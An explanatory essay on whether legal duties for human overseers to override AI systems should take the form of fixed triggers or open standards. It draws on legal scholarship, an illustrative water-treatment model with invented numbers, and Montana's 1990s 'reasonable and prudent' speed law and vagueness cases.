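# Rules or Open Standards for When a Human Overseer Must Override an AI

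## What a duty to override is, and how rules differ from standards

In human oversight of an automated system, a person called the overseer watches the system and can intervene. To override is to reject, reverse or replace the system's output, to take over from it, or to stop it. Lawmakers and employers rely on oversight in cars, hospitals, cockpits, courts and welfare offices, and lately for AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Often somebody has also written down when the overseer must step in, and the wording can take two different forms.

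Suppose an operator watches an AI system that doses chlorine into a town's drinking water. Her employer could tell her to stop the system when an alarm sounds, which happens when the chlorine reading passes a limit that engineers set months earlier. This instruction is a bright-line trigger, a rule that requires an override when a fact specified in advance occurs. She, her manager and a judge would all agree on whether the alarm sounded. Her employer could instead tell her to stop the system "if necessary". This is an open standard, a duty whose content someone settles case by case, often after the event. The operator has to decide on the spot what counts as necessary, and if people fall ill, someone else will decide again later, with more time and knowledge of the outcome.

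American judges had much the same disagreement about motorists. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004), a primer for law students, reproduces the legal scholar Pierre Schlag's account of it. Oliver Wendell Holmes would have required every driver to stop and look at an unguarded railway crossing. Benjamin Cardozo would have required reasonable caution, and he could describe crossings where stopping to look was more foolish than not stopping. Under Holmes's rule, drivers know what to do before they reach the tracks, while under Cardozo's standard they have a better chance of a fair hearing if the circumstances were unusual.

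### Powers, duties and who owes them

A duty to override is an obligation to override an AI in stated circumstances, backed by a penalty such as a fine, a damages award, or the loss of a licence or job. It differs from a power to override, which a stop button gives an operator without obliging her to use it.

Much of the law and writing on AI oversight concerns only the power to override, not a duty to use it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, as requiring that a human be *able* to override. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores override and shutdown mechanisms on a five-point scale, from policies that never mention them to policies with well-documented mechanisms that are easily accessible in every relevant scenario. A country could earn the top mark without ever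 penalising an overseer who failed to intervene. The design principles in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) include that overseers know they may override, and that doing so does not harm their careers where managers measure throughput. Career consequences matter for duties too, because an operator who would lose her bonus for stopping the plant and her job for failing to stop it will act on whichever loss she fears more.

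In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) distinguished rules that give someone the authority to decide from rules that determine the result. A police officer who may ticket only drivers going above 55 miles an hour has authority and knows whom she may ticket. An officer ordered to "ensure safe driving" also has authority, but must decide for herself what that requires. An overseer with the power to override an AI but no duty to do so is in much the same position as the second officer, except that she need not be blamed if she does nothing.

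Duties also differ in who owes them. In the AI Act, a provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. At the water plant, the provider would be the software company and the deployer would be the utility. Article 14 covers design, which is the provider's responsibility. Article 26, as Bauer summarises it, requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Neither article specifies when the night operator must stop the dosing. If she has an override duty, it probably comes from her contract, a professional code or the ordinary law of negligence.

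A utility can therefore meet its own duty by hiring and training well while the operator breaches hers. The opposite mismatch is worse, because the operator can still have a duty after her employer has made it impossible to perform. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. An employer can take away most of these. A dead stop button removes the power, and a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander removes the control. When several people share the work, "stop it if necessary" also doesn't specify who must stop it.

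Under a duty to override, people are also penalised mostly for doing nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human who acts as a gate, without whom the system produces no decision, from one who acts as a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs on its own. A manager who must sign off each payment is a gate. The water operator is a switch, because the chlorine keeps flowing if she does nothing. Any breach on her part will be an omission, which will look the same to an observer as competent monitoring. To penalise her, someone has to identify the moment when doing nothing became wrong. A trigger specifies that moment in advance, while an open standard leaves it to be decided afterwards.

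### When the law gets its content

That difference in timing is also the clearest way to tell rules from standards, a distinction scholars have never agreed on. *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020) describes the usual division as one between nonvague and vague law, and objects that classifying laws by vagueness is itself vague. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, used timing instead, as part of an argument about what each form costs to write and apply. A rule has its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or agency applies it. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates this with water pollution. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid releasing hazardous substances and leave a court to decide afterwards whether the substance released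 was hazardous.

Kaplow insists that the difference between rules and standards is separate from the difference between simple and complicated law, though people often confuse the two. Tax codes consist largely of rules, and they are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. In a negligence case over a modest sum, nobody commissions many expert studies, and the court applies an open standard to a handful of facts. So a twelve-page table of chlorine limits that vary with flow, temperature and season is still a rule, because the operator could in principle look up the answer before acting. "Stop if necessary" is a standard, even if a busy tribunal might apply it by asking only whether she rang her supervisor.

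Kaplow's test also depends on more than wording. If everyone knows that courts will follow a particular government study of which substances are dangerous, he treats an open-ended ban on hazardous releases as essentially a rule. By the same reasoning, "stop if necessary" works as a trigger if every inspector at a plant is known to follow one page of the manufacturer's manual. The form can also change over time. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a law that landlords must provide "habitable" flats. If one court holds that a flat without heating is not habitable and later courts rely on that ruling, the standard has acquired a trigger. Conversely, a speed limit becomes more like a standard if judges keep excusing violations. If managers at the water plant tolerate every ignored alarm, the plant has no bright-line trigger, even if a notice on the wall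 sets one out.

On Schauer's account, a rule exists only where people treat it as a reason to act even when a different action would better serve its purpose. An operator who consults an alarm and then does whatever seems best is following only a rule of thumb.

### Two kinds of misfit

Obeying a rule even when it conflicts with its purpose leads to bad results, as Schauer illustrates with a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign. The sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not mention bears or pigs.

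In oversight, a trigger is over-inclusive when it requires an override that does harm. For example, a failed sensor sets off an alarm, and the operator stops the dosing as required, which sends untreated water to the town. A trigger is under-inclusive when it omits an override that someone needed to make, as when a clogged sensor shows a normal reading while the operator can see the chlorine tank emptying at four times its usual rate. In theory, a standard avoids both errors because the court can fit the duty to the facts of the case. Korobkin replies that courts make mistakes too, and that people who cannot predict the court's decision will misjudge what the standard requires.

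### Forms between the extremes

Drafters have plenty of room between the alarm and "if necessary", and the intermediate forms repair different errors.

The simplest is a trigger with an exception, such as "stop the system when the alarm sounds, unless a second sensor shows a normal reading." The exception prevents some unnecessary stops caused by false alarms. On Korobkin's account this is still a rule, though a more complex one, because the operator can check the exception as easily as the alarm. The wording matters, because an exception such as "unless stopping would be unsafe" would leave the whole decision to the operator's judgement.

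A drafter can also start from a standard and list examples: stop the system if it doses without a flow reading, ignores a command, or malfunctions in a similar way. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, regard this as a third form of law, separate from rules and standards. They discuss a ban on leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle. A judge cannot acquit someone who left a dog in the car, however good the excuse, and cannot extend the ban to an alligator. Whether it covers rabbits and hamsters is open to argument. Parchomovsky and Stein think such lists provide certainty with less effort than a complete set of rules would. But their method relies on new cases resembling old ones, which is a weakness with AI systems because the next failure may not resemble anything on the list.

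Under a rebuttable presumption, an operator who leaves the system running after an alarm has acted wrongly unless she can show a good reason. Schauer thinks familiar legal systems work broadly this way, with a limited set of rules that have presumptive but not conclusive force. Presumptions can also run against manufacturers. Bauer notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes one for cases where technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. An overseer's ability to rebut a presumption against her depends heavily on records, so the chance to do so may be worth little if the plant kept no log of what was on her screen.

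Finally, a drafter can combine a trigger with a residual standard, requiring the operator to stop the system when the alarm sounds and at any other time when it is necessary. This covers the clogged sensor but not the broken one. It also removes a protection for the operator. A trigger alone can serve as a safe harbour, meaning conduct specified in advance that protects a person from liability whatever the outcome, so she could leave the system alone if the alarm stayed silent. Under the residual clause, she can be liable even then. Schauer observes that widening a rule to keep out the bear looks like a bolder use of authority than waiving it for the guide dog. The difference is easy to see with override duties, because an unwritten exception excuses an operator, whereas one who is punished for not acting during the alarm's silence learns only at the hearing what her duty was.

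### What recent definitions leave open

Two definitions of human oversight from 2026 do not choose among these forms. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone prepared for the role and in a position to "consciously monitor operations and intervene, if necessary," to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), who include Baum and Laux, describe people intervening when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" indicate that they should.

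Under Kaplow's test, "if necessary" could be a rule or a standard, although it sounds like an open standard. A regulator could define it beforehand with a list of alarms, or a court could decide what it required after an accident. Baum and Laux concede that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough", which makes the advance list hard to write. In the longer definition, established criteria suggest triggers, professional judgement suggests a standard, and a legal provision could be either. Gaube and colleagues do not rank these three grounds, so the definition does not settle what an operator should do when no alarm sounds but she judges from experience that she should stop. This is not a serious fault, since both papers set out to describe what oversight is and what makes it work. An employer or legislature that copies either phrase into a binding duty would still have to specify when an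 override is required.

### Four questions to ask of any wording

The first consideration is predictability, meaning whether the overseer can tell, at the time, if she must act. Where the penalty is criminal, an unpredictable duty may be invalid, because under the vagueness doctrine courts strike down a penal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it arbitrarily.

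The next question is who is liable after an accident, and whether the overseer could have protected herself beforehand. The answer may differ for her employer and the manufacturer, who owe duties of their own.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. Korobkin argues that it pushes courts applying standards toward condemning conduct that was reasonable at the time. Under a rule, the court only has to establish whether the triggering fact occurred, so the bias has much less effect.

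The wording of the duty also changes what overseers do, but theory predicts effects in opposite directions. Korobkin points out that risk-averse people will stay well clear of an uncertain line. A risk-averse overseer would therefore override the system to protect herself from blame, even when leaving it alone would have been better. But he also cites experiments in which people read ambiguous facts in their own favour, and an overseer who does that will conclude that she didn't need to intervene. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, also makes her less likely to intervene. A trigger avoids some of these problems, but it can lead people to ignore anything that falls short of it. Korobkin suggests that where the law bans noise above 100 decibels, even considerate neighbours may come to think that 99 is fine, and an operator with an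 alarm may likewise stop looking at the tank. He doubted that any general theory could predict which effect would be stronger, and thought it would depend on the facts of the situation.

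## A numerical comparison of a fixed trigger and an open standard

This example returns to the water operator, using illustrative numbers that don't come from a real plant. Her dosing system makes 1,000 decisions, and she can see the chance that each one is wrong. A wrong decision that nobody catches does 100 units of harm. An override always prevents that harm, but it does 5 units of harm itself in a routine case, where the plant can switch to manual dosing, and 30 in an urgent one, where firefighters may be drawing on the supply.

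She should override when p, the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm exceeds the loss from overriding. That means 100p > 5 in routine cases and 100p > 30 in urgent ones, so the ideal thresholds are 5% and 30%.

| Cases | Chance of error | Expected harm if left alone | Cost of override | Best action | Loss if she gets the whole group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 routine | 2% | 2 | 5 | Leave | 1,200 |
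| 400 routine | 8% | 8 | 5 | Override | 1,200 |
| 100 urgent | 20% | 20 | 30 | Leave | 1,000 |
| 100 routine | 50% | 50 | 5 | Override | 4,500 |

Even a perfect operator incurs a total loss of 5,300 units, with 2,500 from overrides and 2,800 from expected harm in the cases she correctly chose not to override. About 28 errors get past her, all in those cases.

### The trigger, free judgement and a more detailed trigger

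Suppose her employer installs an alarm that sounds above 5% and orders her to stop the system whenever it does. She now handles all 900 routine cases correctly. But she also stops the system in the 100 urgent cases, losing 30 each time to avoid an expected harm of 20. Her total loss is 1,000 more than under the ideal policy, all because the trigger is over-inclusive in urgent cases.

Now her employer removes the alarm and tells her to override "if necessary". If she picks the wrong action in a fraction e of the cases in each group, she loses 7,900e, where 7,900 is the total of the last column. She does better than she did with the alarm only if e is below about 12.7%. For example, she loses 790 if she gets one case in ten wrong, and about 1,130 if she gets one in seven wrong.

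A uniform error rate is a crude assumption, because most operators would notice a case in which the system is as likely to be wrong as right. If an operator makes no errors in those cases and errs at rate e in the rest, she loses only 3,400e, and e can reach 29% before the alarm does better than she does.

The employer could also set the alarm at 5% for routine cases and 30% for urgent ones. This two-part trigger loses nothing. It is still a rule, but it removes the over-inclusiveness that made discretion look attractive, so people who complain that rules are too blunt are often objecting to simple rules. As with any exception to a trigger, though, someone has to define "urgent" by a fact that anyone can check, such as the flow through the fire hydrants.

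Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, raised an objection to Kaplow's economic model of the choice that also applies to this calculation. To compare a rule with a standard, a lawmaker must estimate the chance of an accident, the likely harm, the cost of legal advice and much else. If she can learn all that, she generally knows enough to write the rule. Otherwise, she has to decide how much to spend on finding out, which requires another calculation with its own costs, and so on indefinitely. Likewise, anyone who could fill in the table above could write the two-part trigger. An open standard is a serious competitor only when the drafter doesn't know the values in the table, and without them she can't compute the 12.7% either. Posner still allowed that models are useful for drawing attention to things that matter even when nobody can measure them precisely, and the water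 plant example is useful in about the same limited way.

### Bad scores and disobedient operators

So far the trigger has had two advantages it may not deserve. It worked from accurate probabilities, and the operator always obeyed it.

Suppose the system reports half the true chance of error. The 8% cases now show 4% and don't set off the alarm, while the urgent cases show 10% and still do. The simple trigger's loss rises from 1,000 to 2,200, and the two-part trigger's rises from zero to 1,200. An operator with other evidence, such as a view of the chlorine tank, might notice that the scores were too low.

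People also disobey triggers, as pilots often do with the rule to break off an unstable landing. If the operator obeys the 5% alarm only 90% of the time, the loss in urgent cases falls to 900, because she rightly ignores some alarms. But she also misses a tenth of the overrides in the 8% group, which adds 120 to the loss, and a tenth of those in the 50% group, which adds 450. The total is 1,470, so using her own judgement now gives a lower loss if her error rate is below about 18.6%. With the same disobedience, the two-part trigger gives a loss of 570. To match that, an operator using her own judgement could be wrong in no more than 7% of cases.

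This assumes that she disobeys at random. If she ignored the alarm only in urgent cases, her disobedience would be an improvement, although her manager could not tell that from the compliance figures.

### Missed overrides and needless ones

The single error rate e also combines two kinds of mistake. If she misses a share m of the overrides she should make, and overrides in a share f of the cases where she shouldn't, she loses 5,700m + 2,200f. An operator who never intervened would lose 5,700, and one who stopped the system every time would lose 2,200.

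Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory attributes these mistakes to two separate factors. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, or response bias, is how much evidence they require before acting. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues also describe monitoring this way, and point out that poor attention, motivation or training can stop an overseer from noticing the relevant cues at all.

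Assume that the cases that need an override look, on average, two standard deviations more alarming to the operator than the others, with the same bell-shaped spread in each group. If she sets her threshold for overriding halfway between the two averages, she misses about 16% of the necessary overrides and overrides about 16% of the cases that don't need it, for a loss of roughly 1,250. If she lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, she misses only 7% of the necessary overrides but overrides 31% of the other cases, and the loss falls to about 1,060. If she raises it by the same amount instead, the loss is about 1,910. Her ability to tell the two groups apart is the same in all three cases. At this level of sensitivity, no threshold brings her loss below 1,000, so even the simple trigger does better.

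The wording of a duty and the penalty for breaching it mostly change her criterion, or how readily she steps in. They do little to help her recognise a bad dose, which takes training, better displays or more time. An alarm can change her criterion and also help her recognise a bad dose. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models a person as using one criterion when an alarm sounds and another when it is silent, since each changes the odds that something is wrong. An operator who relaxes when a good alarm is silent is therefore reasoning correctly, but she may miss a problem if the sensor has clogged.

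*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) put AI models in the overseer's place, and its results show why accuracy alone is a poor measure. Five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The evidence of the violation was always visible, and the researchers varied how much checking the recommender claimed to have done. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but longer accounts of the checking led some of them to reject more correct recommendations. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Anthropic models barely changed. People may respond differently, but a manager who counted only caught errors would have rated all five models as nearly perfect.

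Measuring m or f in a real workplace is expensive. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources. Without empirical tests, an employer who trusts an overseer's judgement is guessing at both m and f.

### What liability does to the threshold

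So far the operator has minimised the total loss to everyone, but in practice she also cares about what happens to her. Suppose each override brings her a loss of k, from paperwork and her manager's irritation, and that if she does nothing and harm follows, she receives a penalty F with probability h. Her average loss from doing nothing is then p × h × F, so she overrides when p exceeds k/(hF).

Let k be 5 and F be 200. If tribunals blame operators in 60% of the cases where harm follows inaction (h = 0.6), the operator's threshold is 4.2%. That is close to the ideal for routine cases but far below the ideal of 30% for urgent ones. She therefore makes defensive overrides in all 100 urgent cases, and the loss is 1,000, the same as under the simple alarm. If h is only 0.1, her threshold rises to 25%. She then rightly lets the system continue in the urgent cases, but she also lets it continue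 in the 400 cases with an 8% chance of harm. Those missed overrides produce a loss of 1,200.

An intermediate chance of punishment, h, gives a worse result than either the lower or the higher one. At h = 0.2 the threshold is 12.5%, so she makes both mistakes and loses 2,200. If a utility responded to missed overrides by raising h from 0.1 to 0.2, it would get a worse result and might conclude that it had not been strict enough.

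She would make the ideal choice if hF equalled the harm of 100 and k equalled the true loss from each override, 5 or 30. The second condition is harder to meet, because the people who need the water during a fire bear most of the loss from an urgent stop and the operator hardly feels it.

A trigger changes h. If her employer reliably punishes her for ignoring an alarm when harm follows, h is close to 1 once the alarm has sounded, and obeying is in her interest whenever the risk is above 2.5%. The alarm sounds only when the risk is above 5%, so she obeys every time. If the trigger also works as a safe harbour, h is zero while the alarm is silent, and she has no selfish reason to look at the tank.

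Under an open standard, h also depends on what she does, since a tribunal is more likely to blame her for ignoring a large risk than a small one. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985) works out the consequences for a profit-maximising firm, though economists usually cite *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee 1986) on the subject. Calfee and Craswell start from the observation that uncertainty has two opposing effects. The firm may escape liability, so it does not bear the whole cost of the risks it runs. But taking more care also makes it more likely to escape liability, which gives it a reason to take more care than is best for society.

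Let x be the risk that the utility tolerates before its staff step in, L(x) the expected harm, and q(x) the chance that a court will find the risk too high and make the utility pay for all the harm. A prime marks how fast a quantity rises with x. At the level of risk that is best for society, the utility has a reason to be too careful if

q′(x)L(x) > [1 − q(x)]L′(x)

and a reason to be too careless if the inequality runs the other way.

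Suppose the best level of risk is 5%, where the expected harm is 5 units and the chance of liability is one half. Cutting the risk by one percentage point reduces expected harm by 1 unit, but the utility would have paid only half of that, so the right-hand side is 0.5. If the same cut lowers the chance of liability by 10 points, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 5, also 0.5, and the two effects cancel out. The utility will be too careful if courts are fairly predictable and the cut lowers the chance by 20 points, and too careless if they are so erratic that it lowers the chance by only 5 points.

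So a slightly vague standard and a very vague one can produce opposite mistakes. Calfee and Craswell also show that a firm may take too much care even when judges are equally likely to err in either direction. They found that too little care is most likely when the best policy reduces the risk almost to zero, because expected damages are then small. This is a concern for oversight of dangerous systems, where drafters most want people to be careful. Too little care is also the only possible distortion if courts award damages only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused. Risk aversion pushes firms towards taking too much care.

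The model assumes that the firm calculates well, but Korobkin objects that people often don't. An operator who reads ambiguous facts in her own favour will underestimate h and step in too late. Hindsight bias also raises the true h, because the tribunal sees only the 28 cases that went wrong, not the hundreds that she left alone without incident. Korobkin reports that even well-trained people who repeatedly judge such cases struggle to overcome this bias. The operator may also misjudge p. People overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, so an operator who has just read about a poisoning might stop the system too often, and one who has sat through a month of false alarms might not stop it often enough.

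These objections apply most strongly to standards that require weighing costs and benefits. Korobkin thinks a standard tied to common practice is easier to predict and less prone to hindsight bias. For example, "stop when a competent operator at a similar plant would stop" leaves less room for interpretation than "stop if necessary", provided that similar plants exist and have run the system long enough to have a common practice.

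Uncertainty is also unpleasant for people subject to it, even if they barely change what they do. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a well-advised company loses more from a greater chance of official disapproval than it can gain by slightly adjusting its conduct. They use this to explain why sophisticated corporations accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear. An operator might likewise prefer the blunt 5% alarm to her own judgement, even though she knows the alarm is wrong in urgent cases.

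Clarity is a matter of degree. In *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, Johnston (1991) grants that bright-line rules are blurry at the edges, but argues that they still give people different incentives from an open balancing test. The operator might dispute whether a half-second chirp counts as an alarm, but that leaves far less in doubt than a dispute over what was necessary.

### How often the question comes up

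The comparison so far leaves out the cost of writing the duty. Kaplow argued that rules cost more to create, while standards cost more each time a person deciding how to act, or a court judging her afterwards, has to work out what they require. A rule is therefore the better choice where the same question comes up often.

Suppose that writing a trigger costs $60,000 more than writing "if necessary", because engineers have to study the system first, and that it saves $12 per decision in staff time, advice and later disputes. (These figures are invented too.) The trigger pays for itself after 5,000 decisions. That would take five years at a plant that made 1,000 decisions a year, or six months if ten such plants shared the same system and trigger.

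The count assumes that the trigger and the standard lead to equally good decisions. If the trigger made the average decision worse by $12, it would never pay for itself. The result also depends heavily on what counts as an occasion for saving money. The relevant number is the number of decisions if operators think about the duty each time they decide, but the number of accidents if nobody thinks about the law until something goes wrong, as in the simplest version of the model that Posner describes. The perfect operator lets through only 28 errors per 1,000 cases, so 5,000 disputes would require nearly 180,000 cases, though a clear rule would surely save more than $12 on each hearing it shortened.

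The argument for rules applies poorly to rare and new failures. The drafter has few cases over which to spread the cost, and they may not be similar. She may also be unable to get the information she needs, since nobody can estimate how often an AI system will fail in a way that no one has yet seen. Updates add to the cost. If the developer replaces the system every year and the engineers have to repeat their study each time, one plant spends $60,000 to save $12,000. Korobkin similarly argues that a rule about safety devices may suit this year's technology but be wrong next year, while a duty to take worthwhile precautions adapts without redrafting.

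But a system's failures can be rare at each site and common overall. One operator may see a particular sensor fault once in her career, while the company that sells the system to 500 plants sees it every month. In Kaplow's terms, the company, or a regulator that collects its reports, is in a better position to write the trigger than any single plant. The argument from frequency supports triggers for the faults that somebody has already counted and a standard for the rest. An operator applying that standard still faces all the problems of an uncertain h.

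### Costs that only the plant knows

The regulator may not know how disruptive an override would be, either. One utility can switch to manual dosing in a minute, while another would have to cut off a hospital's supply. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, ask whether rules or standards work better when the regulator lacks this kind of information. Their main example is how much capital banks should hold. Each bank knows whether extra capital would be cheap or expensive for it, but the regulator must set one requirement for all of them.

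A regulator that sets a rule guesses the right requirement, and the banks comply. If it instead announces a vague standard, it can watch what the banks do before fixing the requirement. If many banks raise their capital, it infers that the cost is low and requires all banks to do the same. Banks that guessed wrong then have to pay to adjust. In one of the paper's numerical examples, extra capital brings a public benefit of 0.5 and costs a bank either 0.1 or 1. Adjusting costs 0.05, and the regulator has no idea what share of banks have low costs. The best rule requires no extra capital and so gains nothing. The standard gains 0.076 per bank on average, even though the low-cost banks turn out to have done more than necessary 55% of the time. The gain shrinks to 0.046 if the regulator starts with a better idea of the costs.

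The advantage disappears when adjustment costs more than the low-cost banks would pay for the capital itself, because all the banks then make the same choice and the regulator learns nothing. It can also disappear when one firm dominates the market, because that firm knows the regulator is watching and may do little in the hope of a lenient requirement. Kotowski and colleagues note that a charge equal to the harm would solve the original problem without either form of law, since each firm would weigh the harm against its own costs. Setting the charge equal to the harm is the same condition as hF = 100 at the water plant.

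Their reasoning suits some oversight duties much better than others. A regulator could tell utilities to provide "adequate" staff and controls, see what they install, and a year later set a number of operators per shift. A utility that had hired too few could then hire more. But once the water has reached the town, the operator on the night shift cannot make up for a missed override, whatever the adjustment cost.

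## Montana's "reasonable and prudent" speed law and the doctrine of vagueness

For a few years in the 1990s, Montana regulated highway speed with an open standard instead of a numerical limit. The Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (1997) required motorists to drive "in a careful and prudent manner" and no faster than was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions. It listed factors to consider, including the traffic, their brakes, the width of the road and the view ahead. Lawyers called it the basic rule, and most people called it "reasonable and prudent".

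The law dated from 1955. According to 930 KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, the national limit of 55 miles an hour replaced it in 1974, and Montana returned to it when the national limit ended in 1995. The state kept numerical limits at night, but Trucknews' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits* reported that it was the only state without a numerical daytime limit for cars. Legal scholars Robert King and Cass Sunstein drew on the episode in *Doing Without Speed Limits* (1999). The episode is a useful comparison because the same roads had a rule, then a standard, then a rule again.

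Some drivers liked being trusted to judge a safe speed. The writer Walter Kirn, quoted in Reason's *I Can't Drive 65*, recalled that he "drove more consciously" under the standard than he ever had. When the state later set a limit of 75, he treated it as a minimum, in rain or sun. This is one man's memory, but it fits Korobkin's suggestion that people with a numerical limit stop thinking about anything below it.

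The standard's effect on safety is unclear. Montana had 215 road deaths in 1995, 198 in 1996 (the standard's first full year), 261 in 1997 and at least 223 in 1998, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all*. Flathead Beacon's *The Legendary Montanabahn* (2015) cites the highway patrol's data specialist, who could not tell whether higher speeds had caused the fatal accidents of those years. The article attributes the law's end more to vagueness and nuisance than to safety.

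### Eighty-five miles an hour on Highway 200

One Sunday in March 1996, Rudy Stanko, a cattle buyer driving a nearly new Camaro, overtook a highway patrol officer. The officer followed him for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour and then gave him a ticket. It was daylight and the road was dry and nearly empty, but it was narrow and hilly, with curves, occasional frost heaves and no shoulders. Stanko testified that he had taken extra care because he knew an officer was behind him, but two juries convicted him.

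In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction by four votes to three. The officer had thought 85 mph was unreasonable, but he offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's attorney general couldn't name one either. He told the court that about 190 officers patrolled the roads, each using his or her own judgement, with no guidelines on the exact speed at which a driver broke the law. One justice asked him to name a speed that was certain to be legal for a new car on a clear, dry interstate with little traffic. He replied that it would depend. When the justice suggested that a driver just wouldn't know, he agreed, but added that "you have a lot of good guidance provided in the statute."

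The majority thought the statute's list of factors was part of the problem, because it didn't indicate how much weight each should get, and in Stanko's case the factors supported different conclusions. Working out a safe speed would have meant calculating sight distances and stopping distances for his particular car, which is normally a job for highway engineers. The court held that even if the police could do this, drivers would still not know when they were committing a crime. Montana therefore could not punish people "for speed alone" without telling them which speed was illegal.

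Chief Justice Turnage answered in dissent that Montanans had apparently understood the law for 43 years. Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, argued that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it for being unclear to others, and that Stanko's driving was plainly unreasonable. The officer had testified that at 85 Stanko could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill, and ranchers used the road to take hay to their cattle. The majority did not think that driving 85 on that road was so clearly illegal. Seven judges with a full record split four to three on that point, so it is hard to believe that the driver could have been sure of it at the time.

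Stanko also received two tickets for reckless driving later in 1996, for going over the crest of a hill at 117 and at 121 miles an hour. The same court upheld both convictions in a second *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), a day after its first ruling. The reckless-driving law didn't specify a speed either. It prohibited driving "in willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property", and the court found that Stanko could reasonably have understood that this covered driving at 117 over a blind crest on a narrow road. Unlike the basic rule, this law required a culpable state of mind, and this time the officers had relied on the hill and the road as well as the speed. Justice Trieweiler, who had written the majority opinion the day before, agreed with the result but objected to a hint that extreme speed might be enough by itself. He asked what speed that would be and wrote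 that "Motorists are entitled to know!"

The Montana Supreme Court reversed another driver's speeding conviction within a week, and in 1999 the legislature adopted numerical limits. A later version of the statute, the Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, sets limits of 70 mph by day and 65 mph by night on most roads outside towns. Drivers may exceed the limit by 10 mph to overtake in a marked passing zone on a two-lane road. Below the limit, they must still drive no faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions". So Montana ended up with a trigger, an exception that anyone can check, and a residual standard close to the wording that the court struck down. A driver now knows one speed that is too fast in any weather, but a ticket for doing 60 on an icy road would raise much the same question as Stanko's.

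### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The Montana court relied on the state constitution but took its tests largely from the US Supreme Court. The vagueness doctrine requires a law to give ordinary people fair notice and to give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to stop them from applying it as they please.

The usual statement of fair notice comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). Oklahoma required its contractors to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", and each day's violation could bring a fine or three to six months in prison. An official complained that a bridge builder was paying some labourers $3.20 a day when the current rate was $3.60, but his own survey had found nearby employers paying from $3.00 to $4.05. The Court held that a law is invalid if people of common intelligence "must necessarily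 guess at its meaning". Contractors would have had to guess which of many wages was the current one and how far the locality extended.

The Court in *Connally* also described the kinds of vague wording that courts had upheld. Some had a technical meaning known in the trade, some had a settled common-law meaning, and in other cases the text or its subject supplied "a standard of some sort". A requirement to run enough streetcars to carry passengers "without crowding" had none of these, and a court in Washington had struck it down because juries could disagree about whether a car was crowded.

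In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court set out both tests. A vague law may trap innocent people, and it hands basic policy decisions to "policemen, judges, and juries", a phrase the Montana court used against the basic rule. Grayned, who had demonstrated outside a school, still lost his challenge to an ordinance against noise that disturbed classes, because the Court thought the school setting made the ordinance clear enough. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court shifted its emphasis to enforcement, calling guidelines for law enforcement the more important part of the doctrine. It struck down a California requirement that people stopped by police on the street produce "credible and reliable" identification, because each officer could decide what was credible.

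The U.S. Supreme Court case *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law with much heavier penalties. A felon caught with a gun normally faced up to 10 years in prison, but at least 15 if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. These included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to apply this phrase to an imagined "ordinary case" of the earlier crime rather than to what the defendant had done. They had to guess how risky a typical attempted burglary was, for example, and how much risk made a crime violent. The Court had tried to explain the clause in four cases since 2007, each time with limited success, and in *Johnson* it struck the clause down as unconstitutionally vague.

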